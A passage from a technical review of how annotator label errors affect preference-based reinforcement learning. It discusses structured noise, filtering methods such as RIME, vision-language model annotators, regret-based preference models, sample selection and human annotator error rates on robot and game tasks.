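When two clips are nearly identical, the second factor is close to zero, so even a badly wrong label barely changes the weights. The same holds for a neural network that gives similar rewards to similar inputs.

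This protection applies to clips with similar content, but clips with similar total rewards may differ greatly in content, such as a fast, stooping walk and a slow, upright one. The reward model learns from labels on such pairs how to weight speed against uprightness, and a wrong label can change those weights substantially.

Margin noise is even more dangerous because it mislabels pairs that the reward model currently *predicts* to be close. Early in training, the model may predict a small gap because it has not yet learned what distinguishes the segments. It has the most to learn from these pairs, but margin noise makes every one of their labels wrong. Under 30% uniform noise, 70% of the labels on the same pairs would be correct.

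### Results on simulated robots

Li and colleagues trained Walker, Quadruped and the running robot HalfCheetah with RIME, which filters suspicious labels. They used 1,000 labels on Walker and HalfCheetah and 4,000 on Quadruped, and flipped 10, 20, 30 or 40% of them. The table gives the mean final return and the standard deviation over five runs for some of these settings.

| Noise | Walker, 30% | Walker, 40% | HalfCheetah, 30% | HalfCheetah, 40% | Quadruped, 30% |
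|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 363 ± 177 | 120 ± 104 | 473 ± 83 | 309 ± 102 | 313 ± 194 |
| Similarity, raw distance | 517 ± 228 | 360 ± 166 | 381 ± 106 | 270 ± 161 | 214 ± 135 |
| Similarity, compressed | 663 ± 173 | 94 ± 90 | 369 ± 163 | 212 ± 107 | 230 ± 152 |
| Magnitude | 625 ± 94 | 271 ± 221 | 440 ± 86 | 114 ± 68 | 216 ± 70 |
| Margin | 498 ± 130 | 113 ± 125 | 182 ± 114 | 2 ± 5 | 195 ± 118 |
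| Hybrid of margin and raw distance | 369 ± 169 | 170 ± 170 | 295 ± 132 | 0 ± 0 | 156 ± 129 |
| Hybrid of margin and magnitude | 338 ± 201 | 90 ± 64 | 403 ± 50 | 79 ± 73 | 130 ± 67 |
| Adversarial | 550 ± 157 | 217 ± 112 | 408 ± 139 | 26 ± 36 | 85 ± 34 |

On HalfCheetah with 30% noise, the return is 182 under margin noise and 473 under uniform noise. On Walker with 40% noise, uniform errors do more harm, with RIME reaching 120, compared with 360 when the errors fall on similar segments.

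The HalfCheetah difference is more than four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The Walker difference is about 2.7 times its standard error, which is weaker evidence given how many conditions the experiment compares. Many other differences are weaker still. On Quadruped at 10%, for example, the hybrid of margin and distance noise lowers the return from 575 to 326, but the standard deviations are 179 and 270.

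Across all three tasks and four error rates, structured noise gave a lower return than uniform noise in 65 of 96 comparisons. It did so in 30 of 32 on HalfCheetah, 24 of 32 on Quadruped and 11 of 32 on Walker. These comparisons are not independent, because the eight structured types at each setting share one uniform baseline of five runs. If that baseline scores high by chance, all eight look harmful. Li and colleagues also tried several weights for the hybrid of margin and magnitude noise and kept one for each setting, apparently the most damaging, which exaggerates the hybrid's effect.

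On simulated robot arms, errors on similar segments harmed learning. In a hammering task with 10% errors, RIME's return was 4,058 under uniform noise and 1,378 under similarity noise. Perhaps a small difference in the arm's position decides whether the hammer hits the nail, so that two segments can be close in raw distance but far apart in reward. Magnitude noise was often milder than uniform noise on the arms. In a button-pressing task with 40% errors, the return was 2,907 under magnitude noise, 1,238 under uniform noise and 68 under margin noise.

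### When filtering makes things worse

Li and colleagues tested three methods that do not filter labels under the same kinds of noise, except the adversarial one: PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, which rewards the agent for exploring where the reward model is uncertain. On HalfCheetah with 40% uniform noise, RIME had the highest return at 309, compared with 296 for RUNE, 234 for PEBBLE and 71 for SURF. With margin noise at the same rate, RIME's return was only 2, compared with 211 for RUNE, 188 for PEBBLE and 171 for SURF.

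Most of this collapse seems to come from the filter, since margin noise hurt PEBBLE's performance only slightly more than uniform noise did. RIME's filter rejects labels to which the reward model assigns a very low probability. Margin noise puts its errors on pairs where the model predicts close to even odds, so neither label has a very low probability and the wrong ones pass. A reward model trained on these wrong labels may then assign low probabilities to correct labels, causing the filter to reject them.

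Li and colleagues conclude that unfiltered methods often do better, and report that RIME was not the best of the four methods in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. The final returns in their tables give lower shares of 81%, 50% and 28%. Being the best of four is also a demanding test, because one of the other three methods can easily score higher by chance. Compared with PEBBLE alone, RIME has the higher mean return in 62 of 96 settings, including 28 of 32 on Quadruped but only 13 of 32 on HalfCheetah. Filtering helps on balance in these experiments, but a designer can't predict from an error rate alone whether it will help.

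Knowing which pairs are likely to be mislabeled helps. On Walker with similarity noise, Li and colleagues gave less weight to labels on similar segments, in addition to using RIME's own filtering. Also using the known error rate to keep only the corresponding share of the safest labels consistently beat plain RIME. Keeping only the safest half, without knowing the rate, helped at error rates of 30% and 40%. In practice, a designer would first have to find out which kinds of pairs the annotators misjudge.

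### Vision-language models as annotators

The noise in these experiments comes from formulas. To study errors that nobody designed, Li and colleagues replaced the annotator with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. They used Qwen 2.5 VL with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The model first described two images of the agent and how they differed with respect to the goal, then chose one based on its description. Li and colleagues discarded the pairs for which it gave no preference.

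They used CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole upright, and Soccer, in which a robot arm moves a ball into a goal. For comparison, they also trained agents on labels with the same share of uniform errors. Returns closer to zero are better on CartPole, and higher returns are better on Soccer.

| Task | Model size | Wrong labels | Return with the model's labels | Return with uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
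| CartPole | 7 billion | 45.8% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole | 32 billion | 7.0% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole | 72 billion | 0.8% | −46 | −23 |
| Soccer | 7 billion | 46.3% | 5 | 67 |
| Soccer | 32 billion | 35.6% | 301 | 362 |
| Soccer | 72 billion | 29.6% | 85 | 3 |

On CartPole, the smallest model got 45.8% of the labels wrong, but an agent trained on its labels still learned the task. Uniform errors at the same rate led to complete failure. Li and colleagues explain that most of the wrong labels concerned similar images, such as poles leaning slightly left and slightly right at nearly the same angle. When the images differed enough to matter, the labels were mostly right, so the reward model learned that upright is better than fallen.

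In the soccer task, by contrast, the arm did not learn to get the ball into the goal from any of the three models' labels, or from labels with uniform errors at the same rates. Many of the mistakes again fell on similar images, but some did not. In one pair, the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view. The model therefore missed the one fact that decides the comparison, in a pair whose rewards differ by about as much as the task allows.

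The runs with the two larger models used a single random seed because computing power was limited. Their ordering is therefore weak evidence, including the 32-billion model's better result on Soccer despite more errors. The CartPole results at 7% are also too weak to establish that uniform errors are safer there. Li and colleagues also observe that the smallest model led to faster learning on CartPole than the larger ones, but this comparison relies on the same single-seed runs.

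### Judging decisions by regret

A careful annotator may also judge by another standard than summed reward, and the best-studied alternative is regret. Let V be the highest return the agent could still obtain from a given state. When actions have predictable results, Knox and colleagues calculate a segment's regret as

regret = V(start) − (total reward in the segment + V(end))

An optimal segment has zero regret, and any other has more.

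In one experimental delivery task, a van drives over a grid of road cells. Each move gives a reward of −1 on plain road and −2 on brick, and reaching the destination gives 50. In segment A, the van makes three moves over brick along the best available route. In segment B, it starts on plain road ten moves from the destination, drives one cell farther away, returns, and drives away again. The rewards total −6 for A and −3 for B, so an annotator who judges by summed reward chooses A only 5% of the time.

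A's regret, however, is zero. The start of B is worth 41 (nine moves at −1 and a final 50) and the end of B is worth 40, so B's regret is 41 − (−3 + 40) = 4. An annotator who judges by regret therefore chooses A 98% of the time.

The regret of a segment is the sum of the regrets of its steps, so a standard reward model can fit such labels perfectly by assigning each step its negative regret as reward. Brick on the best route then gets no penalty, while wasted moves on low-penalty road get a large one. The title of *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* refers to this confusion.

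An agent trained on this reward may still take the best route, since only optimal steps avoid a penalty. But the learned reward reflects which steps are good in one particular layout. If the destination moves, the learned reward is still highest along the old route, whereas the true rewards for road and brick would still apply.

#### What unlimited labels can reveal

Knox and colleagues also ask which standard is better for annotators to use. They call a preference model identifiable if unlimited labels generated by that model, covering every possible pair of segments, determine a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. They prove that the regret model is identifiable. The optimal segments are exactly those with zero regret, so annotators who follow this model prefer them to any suboptimal segment more than half the time. With enough labels, the learner can identify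 the optimal segments and, from them, the optimal actions.

Summed reward lacks this property in several situations. One is a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that wins a prize or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10. An error-free annotator who compares outcomes prefers winning to safety and safety to losing whether the prize is 9 or 11, so no number of these labels can show whether the gamble is worth taking. If the annotator instead makes errors as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the error rate shows how large the prize is. An annotator who judges by regret prefers whichever action was the better bet, regardless of the outcome, so even error-free labels show whether the gamble is worth taking.

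Tasks that can end early cause a different problem. Labels on segments of equal length can't be used to detect a constant added to every reward, and in these tasks such a constant can reverse the agent's behavior. For example, if reaching the goal ends the task, an agent that receives a reward of -1 per step hurries there, but changing the reward to +1 per step makes it avoid the goal forever.

The theorem concerns hypothetical annotators who always recognise optimal behaviour, and it doesn't show that people judge by regret.

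#### The human study

To find out how people do judge, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them the delivery task, with rewards expressed in dollars. Each participant practised driving the van and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who scored badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, they were left with 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

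When two segments' total rewards differed by a fixed amount, people still tended to prefer the one that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of about 0.3, so they took account of where a segment starts and ends. In cross-validation, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the regret model typically gave people's answers a probability of about 57%, and the summed-reward model about 54%. The regret model describes people's choices better, but both models leave most of their behaviour unexplained.

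The choice of model mattered most when labels were scarce. With training sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one, although the regret model's average return was nearly always slightly higher. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without those pairs, that model produced policies worse than random driving.

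### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Regret measures a segment against perfect behaviour, but an annotator may not expect the agent to behave perfectly. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, illustrate the difference with a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver but may be fatal for a car that sometimes swerves. An annotator who watches a flawless drive along the cliff and prefers it is right about the clip, but the label may teach an imperfect agent to take the cliff road, where it will eventually fall.

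In their model, the annotator imagines some policy for the agent and judges each action by its advantage under that policy, which is how much better or worse the action is than what the imagined agent would do on average. If the imagined policy is optimal, the model reduces to regret. The best belief for an annotator to hold is one whose labels lead to the best policy that training can produce. With a finite set of pairs, a small network or unreliable motors, the trained agent will fall short of optimal, so the annotator should allow for this rather than imagine a perfect agent.

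Dandekar and colleagues show that if the annotator misjudges the long-run value of one action in one state by δ, the trained agent's expected return falls by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The bound applies only to error-free labels on single steps and an agent that obeys every label, so it leaves out most of what a neural network does when it generalises from one pair to others.

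They tested a less restricted case on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal worth 200 and two cliff cells worth −200. The agent acted at random some fraction of the time. A scripted annotator labelled 100 random trajectories, assuming a value for that fraction that could be wrong. Training used a method that learns the policy directly from the labels, without a separate reward model. The table gives average returns.

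| Annotator assumes | Agent never acts at random | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% random | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the highest return in three of the four columns. The exception is the agent with 10% random actions, for which an annotator who assumed perfection did better. For the clumsier agents, assuming perfection lowered the return by about 0.4 to 1.1 points. Underrating a perfect agent lowered it by between 4.4 and 6.2 points. On this small grid, underrating the agent therefore did more damage than overrating it, although the cliff example suggests that overrating is the greater worry.

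People's beliefs can also shift their labels slightly. Dandekar and colleagues asked people to compare 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each pair showed one faster and one more cautious drive, both legal. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well, another had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group had watched neither. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.31, so ignoring ties, a random member of the crash group answered more cautiously than a random member of the good-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

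The result is suggestive, but the analysis left out much of the data. Attention checks cut the sample from 259 people to 146, balancing the groups cut it to 138, and only answers given with extreme confidence counted. Watching a crash may also make people more cautious in general without changing their beliefs about this car. However, participants' written comments suggest that beliefs did change, since the crash group rated the car's skills lower.

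### How much a wrong model of the annotator matters

Nobody has a perfect model of human judgment, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model produces a slightly wrong reward or a useless one. The main theoretical results concern demonstrations rather than comparisons. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves both a pessimistic result and an optimistic one.

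The pessimistic result applies to tasks with continuous actions. For any assumed model of the demonstrator and any set of demonstrations, there could be a real demonstrator who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong, with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. But no person would behave like this demonstrator, because the proof constructs it by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions in the data and leaving those of very similar actions unchanged.

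The optimistic result requires the log-probability of each action to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, as a parameter rises, an action that has started to become less likely must not become more likely again. If c measures how strongly the function curves, then

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) · average divergence

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choices and the model's predictions, which is zero when the two match. Halving it halves the bound on the squared error, which lowers the bound on the typical error by about 30%.

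Hong and colleagues simulated short-sighted demonstrators and demonstrators who overestimated their control on a slippery grid, and found that small divergences went with small reward errors. They then collected demonstrations from ten people landing a simulated spacecraft, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The inferred reward improved steadily as the researchers moved the assumed model from a near-perfect pilot towards an imitation of these people. In each experiment, only one number was unknown, such as the position of the landing pad, so the results may not extend to a reward model with many thousands of parameters.

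A similar bound is plausible for comparisons if the reward is a weighted sum of features, because the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability p is then concave in the weights. But its curvature is proportional to p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 for a tie to 0.0025 for a reward gap of 6. A small misfit on pairs with wide gaps could therefore accompany a large error in the weights. If the reward is a neural network, the log-probability is generally not concave in the weights.

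A departure from rationality can be useful if the learner has a correct model of it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated demonstrators with various biases, including short-sightedness, optimism and exaggerated reactions to loss, and gave the learner the correct model of each. In small random environments, every bias except exaggerated reactions to loss had some strength at which it revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did.

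Their driving example shows why. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars the same way however much they value speed, so the learner gets almost no information about which of four possible rewards is the true one. A driver who plans three steps ahead pulls out to overtake if speed matters enough to them and merges otherwise. Watching this driver gives the learner about as much information as narrowing the four rewards down to two. Errors in comparisons help for the same reason when they reveal the size of the prize in the gamble above.

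The benefit depends on modelling the bias correctly. When Chan and colleagues treated biased demonstrators as merely noisy, the inferred reward was often worse than the learner's initial guess. For example, if a short-sighted traveller takes a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond the planning horizon, a learner that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the two rewards are nearly equal. A learner that knew the type of bias often did much better, even if it assumed the wrong strength. In one test, even a learner that assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness did better than one that assumed only noise. If this carries over to comparisons, a rough model of how annotators judge would be useful.

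### Why more labels do not remove these errors

More labels reduce chance variation in the answers, so the fitted reward converges to whatever best matches the annotator's answer frequencies. Suppose segment A is truly better than B by 0.5, but the annotator's standard makes B better by 0.5. Each vote then has a 62% chance of going to B. The majority favours B 80% of the time with 11 votes and 99% with 101, so the extra votes make the wrong ranking more likely.

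The bound of Hong and colleagues also doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, and only a better model of the person lowers it. New pairs can help only if the annotator judges them correctly, as when a longer clip shows the crash that a shorter one left out.

A lasting error in the reward doesn't always produce a bad policy. In the delivery task, a few hundred human preferences were enough to learn a near-optimal route, even under the less accurate model of how people judge. The danger is greater when the misjudged pairs determine what the agent should do, as with a ball already in the goal or a road along a cliff. Dandekar and colleagues suggest giving annotators better information instead of collecting more labels. Designers could describe the agent's limitations before the comparisons begin and show annotators its current behaviour periodically during training.

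## How the training loop amplifies or averages out label errors

Annotators compare clips from the agent's own experience. If a wrong label changes the agent's behaviour, it also changes which pairs the annotators see next, which affects how soon later labels can correct the mistake.

### One wrong label, followed through the loop

Suppose a robot is learning to walk. Half of its recent clips show it stepping upright, and the other half show it lunging forward and falling. The annotator accidentally chooses the lunge in one pair. When the program refits the reward model, the reward for lunging rises and the reward for stepping falls. PEBBLE then recomputes the rewards for all of the robot's stored experience, so this one label changes the reward for every stored lunge. The robot trains on these rewards and lunges more often.

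The next clips come from this changed policy. If a share p of them show stepping, a random pair contains one step and one lunge with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when p is 0.5, 18% when p is 0.1 and 4% when p is 0.02. In a session of 50 labels, about 25, 9 or 2, respectively, compare a step with a lunge. The rest compare two lunges or two steps and give no direct evidence about whether the robot should lunge. At an error rate of 20%, the chance that most of the step-lunge labels are wrong is 0.04% with 25 labels, 2% with 9 and 20% with only 1.

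The loop corrects overrated behaviours better than underrated ones. When a behaviour's reward is too high, it appears in many later clips, which gives annotators many chances to mark it down. But an underrated behaviour disappears from the clips, so no later label raises its reward. PEBBLE has some protection against this because it draws pairs from its whole memory of past steps. QPA, a later method, draws pairs from the current policy's behaviour instead, so that the labels apply to what the agent is doing now.

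*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) shows a QPA agent caught this way in a maze. After the first four comparisons, the reward model favoured the upper-left region, and the agent was still there after 20. The paper's own method trains three agents that share one reward model. One of the three had found the right route by the 12th comparison, and comparing its path with the others' corrected the reward for all of them. This was a single illustrative run. Over five runs, the paper's method averaged 146 after 20 comparisons and QPA averaged 111, with standard deviations of 29 and 14. An agent can get stuck like this even if the first labels are correct, because four comparisons give very little information about a maze.

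The annotator's error rate can also depend on the policy. In the draft paper *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to land on the left half of a pad, using a language model to judge text descriptions of its flights. Before training, the judge preferred the left landing in 98% of test pairs. In training, all five runs crashed in every episode, because an untrained policy almost always crashes and the descriptions omitted the speeds that distinguish a near-landing from a violent impact. Adding speeds and leg contact to the descriptions raised the judge's accuracy on clearly different crashes from 74% to 78%, but on nearly equal crashes it stayed at 53%. The craft then landed in 27% of episodes, compared with 92% with error-free labels. Yu attributes the remaining gap to the nearly equal crashes, which dominate early training.

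A wrong reward also reaches the policy through the Q-function, which estimates the long-run reward that follows each action. PEBBLE keeps the policy from its exploratory pre-training but resets the Q-function, which then learns from a reward model fitted to a few noisy labels. Cheng and colleagues observed a sharp drop in performance after this reset on Walker and Quadruped with 30% label errors, and argue that the biased Q-function erases what the policy learned in pre-training. Pre-training the reward model as well made the drop smaller, which supports their account, although they didn't measure the Q-function's bias separately.

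### Choosing the pairs on which reward models disagree

To save annotators' time, many programs request labels for the pairs on which the reward model's predictions are least certain. Disagreement sampling, which Christiano and colleagues used, picks the pairs on which the predictions of several reward models differ most. Another rule picks the pairs with the highest entropy, those with predicted probabilities closest to 50%.

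Both rules favour pairs that look close. If several predictions between 0 and 1 have an average of m, their variance can't exceed m(1 − m), which is 0.25 for an average of 0.5 but only 0.09 for an average of 0.9. The models can therefore disagree most when their average prediction is near 0.5. Such an average may mean that the models haven't yet learned what matters, or that the two segments are about equally good.

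When the selection rule favors pairs with similar rewards, an annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry model makes more mistakes. With β = 1, such an annotator is wrong 38% of the time at a reward gap of 0.5 and 5% of the time at a gap of 3. If the pairs are split evenly between these two gaps, the overall error rate is 21%. If the selection rule raises the share of pairs with the smaller gap to 80%, the error rate rises to 31%, even though the annotator is no less careful.

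In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues tested whether rules for choosing which pairs to label are counterproductive. They trained PEBBLE on Quadruped with their scripted annotators and varied only how the pairs were chosen. Disagreement and entropy sampling gave higher returns than random choice. Coverage sampling, which selects dissimilar pairs, was no better than random choice and slowed the program down.

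Lee and colleagues also counted ties with the Equal annotator, which answers "equal" on hard pairs. Disagreement and entropy sampling drew more ties than the other rules, yet led to higher returns. So these rules do pick hard pairs, and on this task the benefit outweighed the harm. Lee and colleagues expect uncertain pairs to carry more information for the reward model, but they didn't test this explanation separately. But an annotator who guessed on hard pairs instead of answering "equal" would give the reward model a wrong label half the time.

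The effect of the selection rule also depends on the kind of error. The rule doesn't change the rate of random slips, and it might even help to correct them, because a wrong label that conflicts with nearby labels can make the reward models disagree, which leads to more questions about the same area. If all the models fit the wrong label, however, they don't disagree and no further questions follow. The margin noise of Li and colleagues is the worst case for this kind of rule, because the rule picks exactly the pairs that the noise mislabels.

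### Getting more out of each label

*SURF* (2022) reduces the number of labels annotators must provide by having the reward model label additional pairs itself. The model predicts which segment is better in pairs that no annotator has seen, then trains on these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were an annotator's answers. According to the paper, pseudo-labels based on unconfident predictions can be wrong and can significantly degrade learning.

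A pseudo-label always matches the model's current prediction. If the model predicts A with probability 0.73, the pseudo-label is A, and training on it raises that probability whether or not A is better. After an annotator's wrong label has shifted the model's predictions, pseudo-labels on similar pairs can shift them further in the same direction. A confidence threshold removes pseudo-labels based on uncertain predictions, but not those based on errors the model has already learned well.

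SURF also cuts shorter clips out of each labelled pair and gives them the original label, so one wrong label becomes several wrong training examples. Even a correct label can become wrong if the cut removes the event that decided the comparison, such as a fall.

Cheng and colleagues compared PEBBLE with three label-saving methods on six tasks, including Walker, where SURF came last. The other two methods were RUNE, which adds an exploration bonus, and MRN, which adjusts the reward model partly according to how well the agent's Q-function performs. The table shows average returns for the first three tasks and average success rates for the robot-arm tasks, over five rates of random label flips up to 30%.

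| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | MRN | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 692 | 211 | 584 | 537 | 838 |
| Cheetah | 605 | 341 | 424 | 539 | 602 |
| Quadruped | 209 | 126 | 153 | 140 | 416 |
| Button Press | 50% | 43% | 27% | 43% | 86% |
| Sweep Into | 19% | 16% | 15% | 15% | 52% |
| Hammer | 26% | 11% | 12% | 6% | 42% |

PEBBLE scores higher than all three label-saving methods on every task, though on Sweep Into the differences are far smaller than the standard deviations of 19 to 30 points. SURF scores 211 on Walker, about what RIME scored there with random labels. The averages understate the effect of a rising error rate, because every method received at least twice as many labels once the rate reached 20%.

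With error-free labels, MRN instead beat PEBBLE, scoring 914 against 877 on Walker, 683 against 620 on Quadruped, and 67% against 37% on Hammer. The flips therefore seem to turn MRN's advantage into a disadvantage, which fits the view of Cheng and colleagues that label-saving methods rely too heavily on each label. But Cheng and colleagues didn't remove SURF's pseudo-labels or RUNE's bonus one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show which component is responsible. The pattern isn't universal, either. In the HalfCheetah runs of Li and colleagues with 40% uniform noise, RUNE did better than PEBBLE, while SURF again came last.

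### Averaging in the reward model

A reward model can reduce the effect of label errors because it fits one function to many labels. Correct labels can outweigh a wrong one, as long as the network doesn't memorise it.

One way to see what the reward model contributes is to remove it. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proposes SPO, an algorithm that works without a reward model. SPO compares each new trajectory with a queue of recent ones, typically 10 to 100. The trajectory's reward is the fraction of these comparisons it wins, divided equally among its time steps.

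Random flips leave the order of the expected win shares unchanged but make each measured share noisy. Suppose two trajectories truly beat 60% and 50% of the queue. If SPO scores a win as +1 and a loss as −1, their average scores are 0.2 and 0. An error rate of 20% shrinks the expected difference from 0.2 to 0.12. The flips also give the measured difference a standard deviation of 0.36 with a queue of 10 and 0.11 with a queue of 100. With the shorter queue, the noise is three times as large as the expected difference. The learning algorithm still averages over many trajectories, but each trajectory's score is very noisy.

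Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a learned reward model on simulated robots. SPO matched or improved on the reward model when no labels were flipped, but with randomly flipped labels it kept up on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. The two versions differed only in how they estimated the reward, so the comparison isolates the effect of having a reward model. The reason for SPO's worse results is less certain. Swamy and colleagues had expected it to be less robust because it lacks the reward model's averaging, but they didn't vary the amount of averaging. Their setup also allowed fresh comparisons throughout training, and freezing the reward model partway consistently lowered performance. A reward model fitted once to a few hundred labels would probably protect less against wrong labels.

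A learned model can also introduce its own errors, which the policy may then exploit. Yu tested a version that rated actions using only a model trained on error-free comparisons. On HalfCheetah, it learned fastest for about 1.2 million steps and then steadily got worse, ending at 798. A version that used the observed comparisons directly reached 1,481. The model's accuracy on pairs of states stayed at about 67% while the policy deteriorated. Yu attributes the decline to the policy exploiting errors in the model's ratings of actions, which its accuracy on states doesn't measure.

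### Adding a critic

Yu's main method keeps the observed comparisons. Eight trajectories start from the same state, and at each time step the program compares every pair of trajectories still running by what happens from that step on. It scores a win as +1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. An action's advantage is its trajectory's average score against the others, and it determines whether the policy takes that action more or less often.

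This score reflects both the quality of the action and the luck of the state in which it was taken. A spacecraft that is already upright over the pad will beat a tumbling one almost regardless of what it does next. A second network, the critic, is trained on the same comparisons to rank states. The program subtracts the result that the critic would predict from the two states alone, so the policy gets credit only for doing better than expected from its position. This lowers the variance of the update. Yu proves that it also leaves the expected update unchanged, provided that the critic has not yet trained on the current batch.

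The table shows final returns on LunarLander, the spacecraft task without the left-half requirement. All four kinds of error made roughly 25% of the labels wrong. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over ten runs.

| Labels | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 262 ± 4 | 258 ± 12 |
| Independent flips | 70 ± 79 | 259 ± 6 |
| Errors near ties | 258 ± 6 | 261 ± 8 |
| Bias towards the first option | 250 ± 12 | 263 ± 6 |
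| First option when unsure | 249 ± 10 | 263 ± 6 |

Independent label flips ruin learning without a critic but barely affect it with one. The critic makes no difference when labels are error-free, so this gap reflects its effect on robustness. It is less clear how the critic reduces the effect of flips. It removes the variation due to the states, and Yu's theory suggests that the remaining signal is then strong enough to learn from, even though the flipped labels in the current batch stay in the calculation. The critic also learns from many comparisons, so individual flips should have little influence on its ranking.

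The theory also explains why errors near ties do less harm. Independent flips at 25% halve the expected score of every comparison, however clear, while near-tie errors leave the clear comparisons almost intact. But halving can't fully explain the collapse. An annotator whose position bias makes a quarter of the labels wrong must be ignoring the content of about half the pairs. That also halves the expected score, yet the return fell only to 250. In a one-step task with five options, the learner without a critic also found the best option in all 20 runs despite 30% flips. Variance that builds up over many steps is a plausible cause, but Yu didn't test it separately.

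The critic's benefit did not extend to other kinds of error. On Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part arm upwards and returns closer to zero are better, the version with a critic scored −86 with error-free labels and −101 with independent flips. It scored −142 with a bias towards the first option and −177 with an annotator who chose the first option when unsure, because one or two of the ten runs failed. The critic gave no significant advantage in any of the six planned comparisons with correlated errors.

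Errors on near-ties are harmless only if the training data also includes enough pairs with a clear winner. The language-model judge also made many of its mistakes on near-ties, but early in that experiment nearly every pair consisted of two crashes, so few had a clear winner.

### Making the pairs easier to tell apart

If annotators guess when clips are similar, a program can reduce their errors by showing them clips that differ more. PB², the method of Driss and colleagues, does this with three agents. The first maximises the learned reward. The other two also receive a bonus when a classifier can tell from a state which agent produced it, so they find different ways to perform the task. They receive the bonus only while their return under the learned reward is at least 90% of the first agent's, which keeps them from adopting behaviour that is unusual but scores poorly.

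The scripted annotator in this experiment answered at random when two segments' returns differed by less than a set fraction of the larger one. With a threshold of 10%, it answers at random for returns of 40 and 37 but labels 40 and 35 correctly. If 60% of the pairs are within the threshold, 30% of the labels are wrong. If more varied behaviour cuts the share of such pairs to 20%, 10% of the labels are wrong.

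With error-free labels, PB² and QPA performed about equally on the simulated robots. With the 10% threshold, PB² reached a return of about 750 on Walker from 100 labels, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE.

Two further tests point to the bonus as the cause. On Walker, setting the bonus to zero while keeping the three agents lowered performance. Replacing the bonus with a separate reward model for each agent also failed to help, doing about as well as QPA on the noisy tasks. Driss and colleagues attribute this to the separate reward models soon becoming alike, which makes the agents behave alike too. They infer that the bonus works by reducing the number of random answers, but the experiment measured returns, not the share of close pairs. More varied agents also explore more, which could improve the reward model even if the error rate stayed the same. The method does not reduce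 accidental errors, such as pressing the wrong key.

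## How good human annotators are, and how policies trained on their labels perform

Researchers can choose a scripted annotator's error rate, but they have to measure a person's, usually by comparing the labels with a reference reward. Measured rates in games and on simulated robots range from 5% to 60%. Carelessness explains only part of this range, because people often apply a sensible standard that the reference reward doesn't contain. Policies trained on human labels are often better than one would expect from the error rates.

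### The first experiments with contractors

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks with 700 human labels each, and on seven Atari games with 5,500 each. They also trained agents on the same tasks with error-free scripted labels, so they could judge the human labels by their effect on the policy.

On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient. On most of the games, results from 5,500 human labels were similar to or slightly worse than those from 5,500 scripted labels, and often about as good as those from 3,300 scripted ones.

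If random slips were the only cause, the formula relating error rate to the number of labels needed would imply an error rate of about 11% on those games, and about 15% on a robotics task where human labels were half as efficient. These estimates are probably too high, because Christiano and colleagues name two other possible causes. Contractors working on the same run may have judged inconsistently with one another, and they worked at an uneven pace, which bunched the labels in narrow parts of the agent's experience. Each task also had only one run with human labels, so luck may account for some of the differences.

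The clearest failure was in Q\*bert, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid and changes the colour of its tiles. With human labels, the agent never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of this game are confusing. They noticed more generally that people needed a while to understand very short clips, and that longer clips of Atari games were often easier to compare.

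On two tasks, policies trained on human labels did better than those trained on scripted labels. For Ant, a four-legged robot, annotators were instructed to prefer clips in which it was standing upright, and this helped the robot learn. The reference reward contained a similar bonus, but it was less useful. In the racing game Enduro, the agent scores by passing other cars, which it rarely manages by random exploration. Annotators tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent scored higher than one trained on the game's own points with a comparable algorithm. Some of these helpful labels would count as errors if checked against the score.

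### Slips and differences of standard in Atari games

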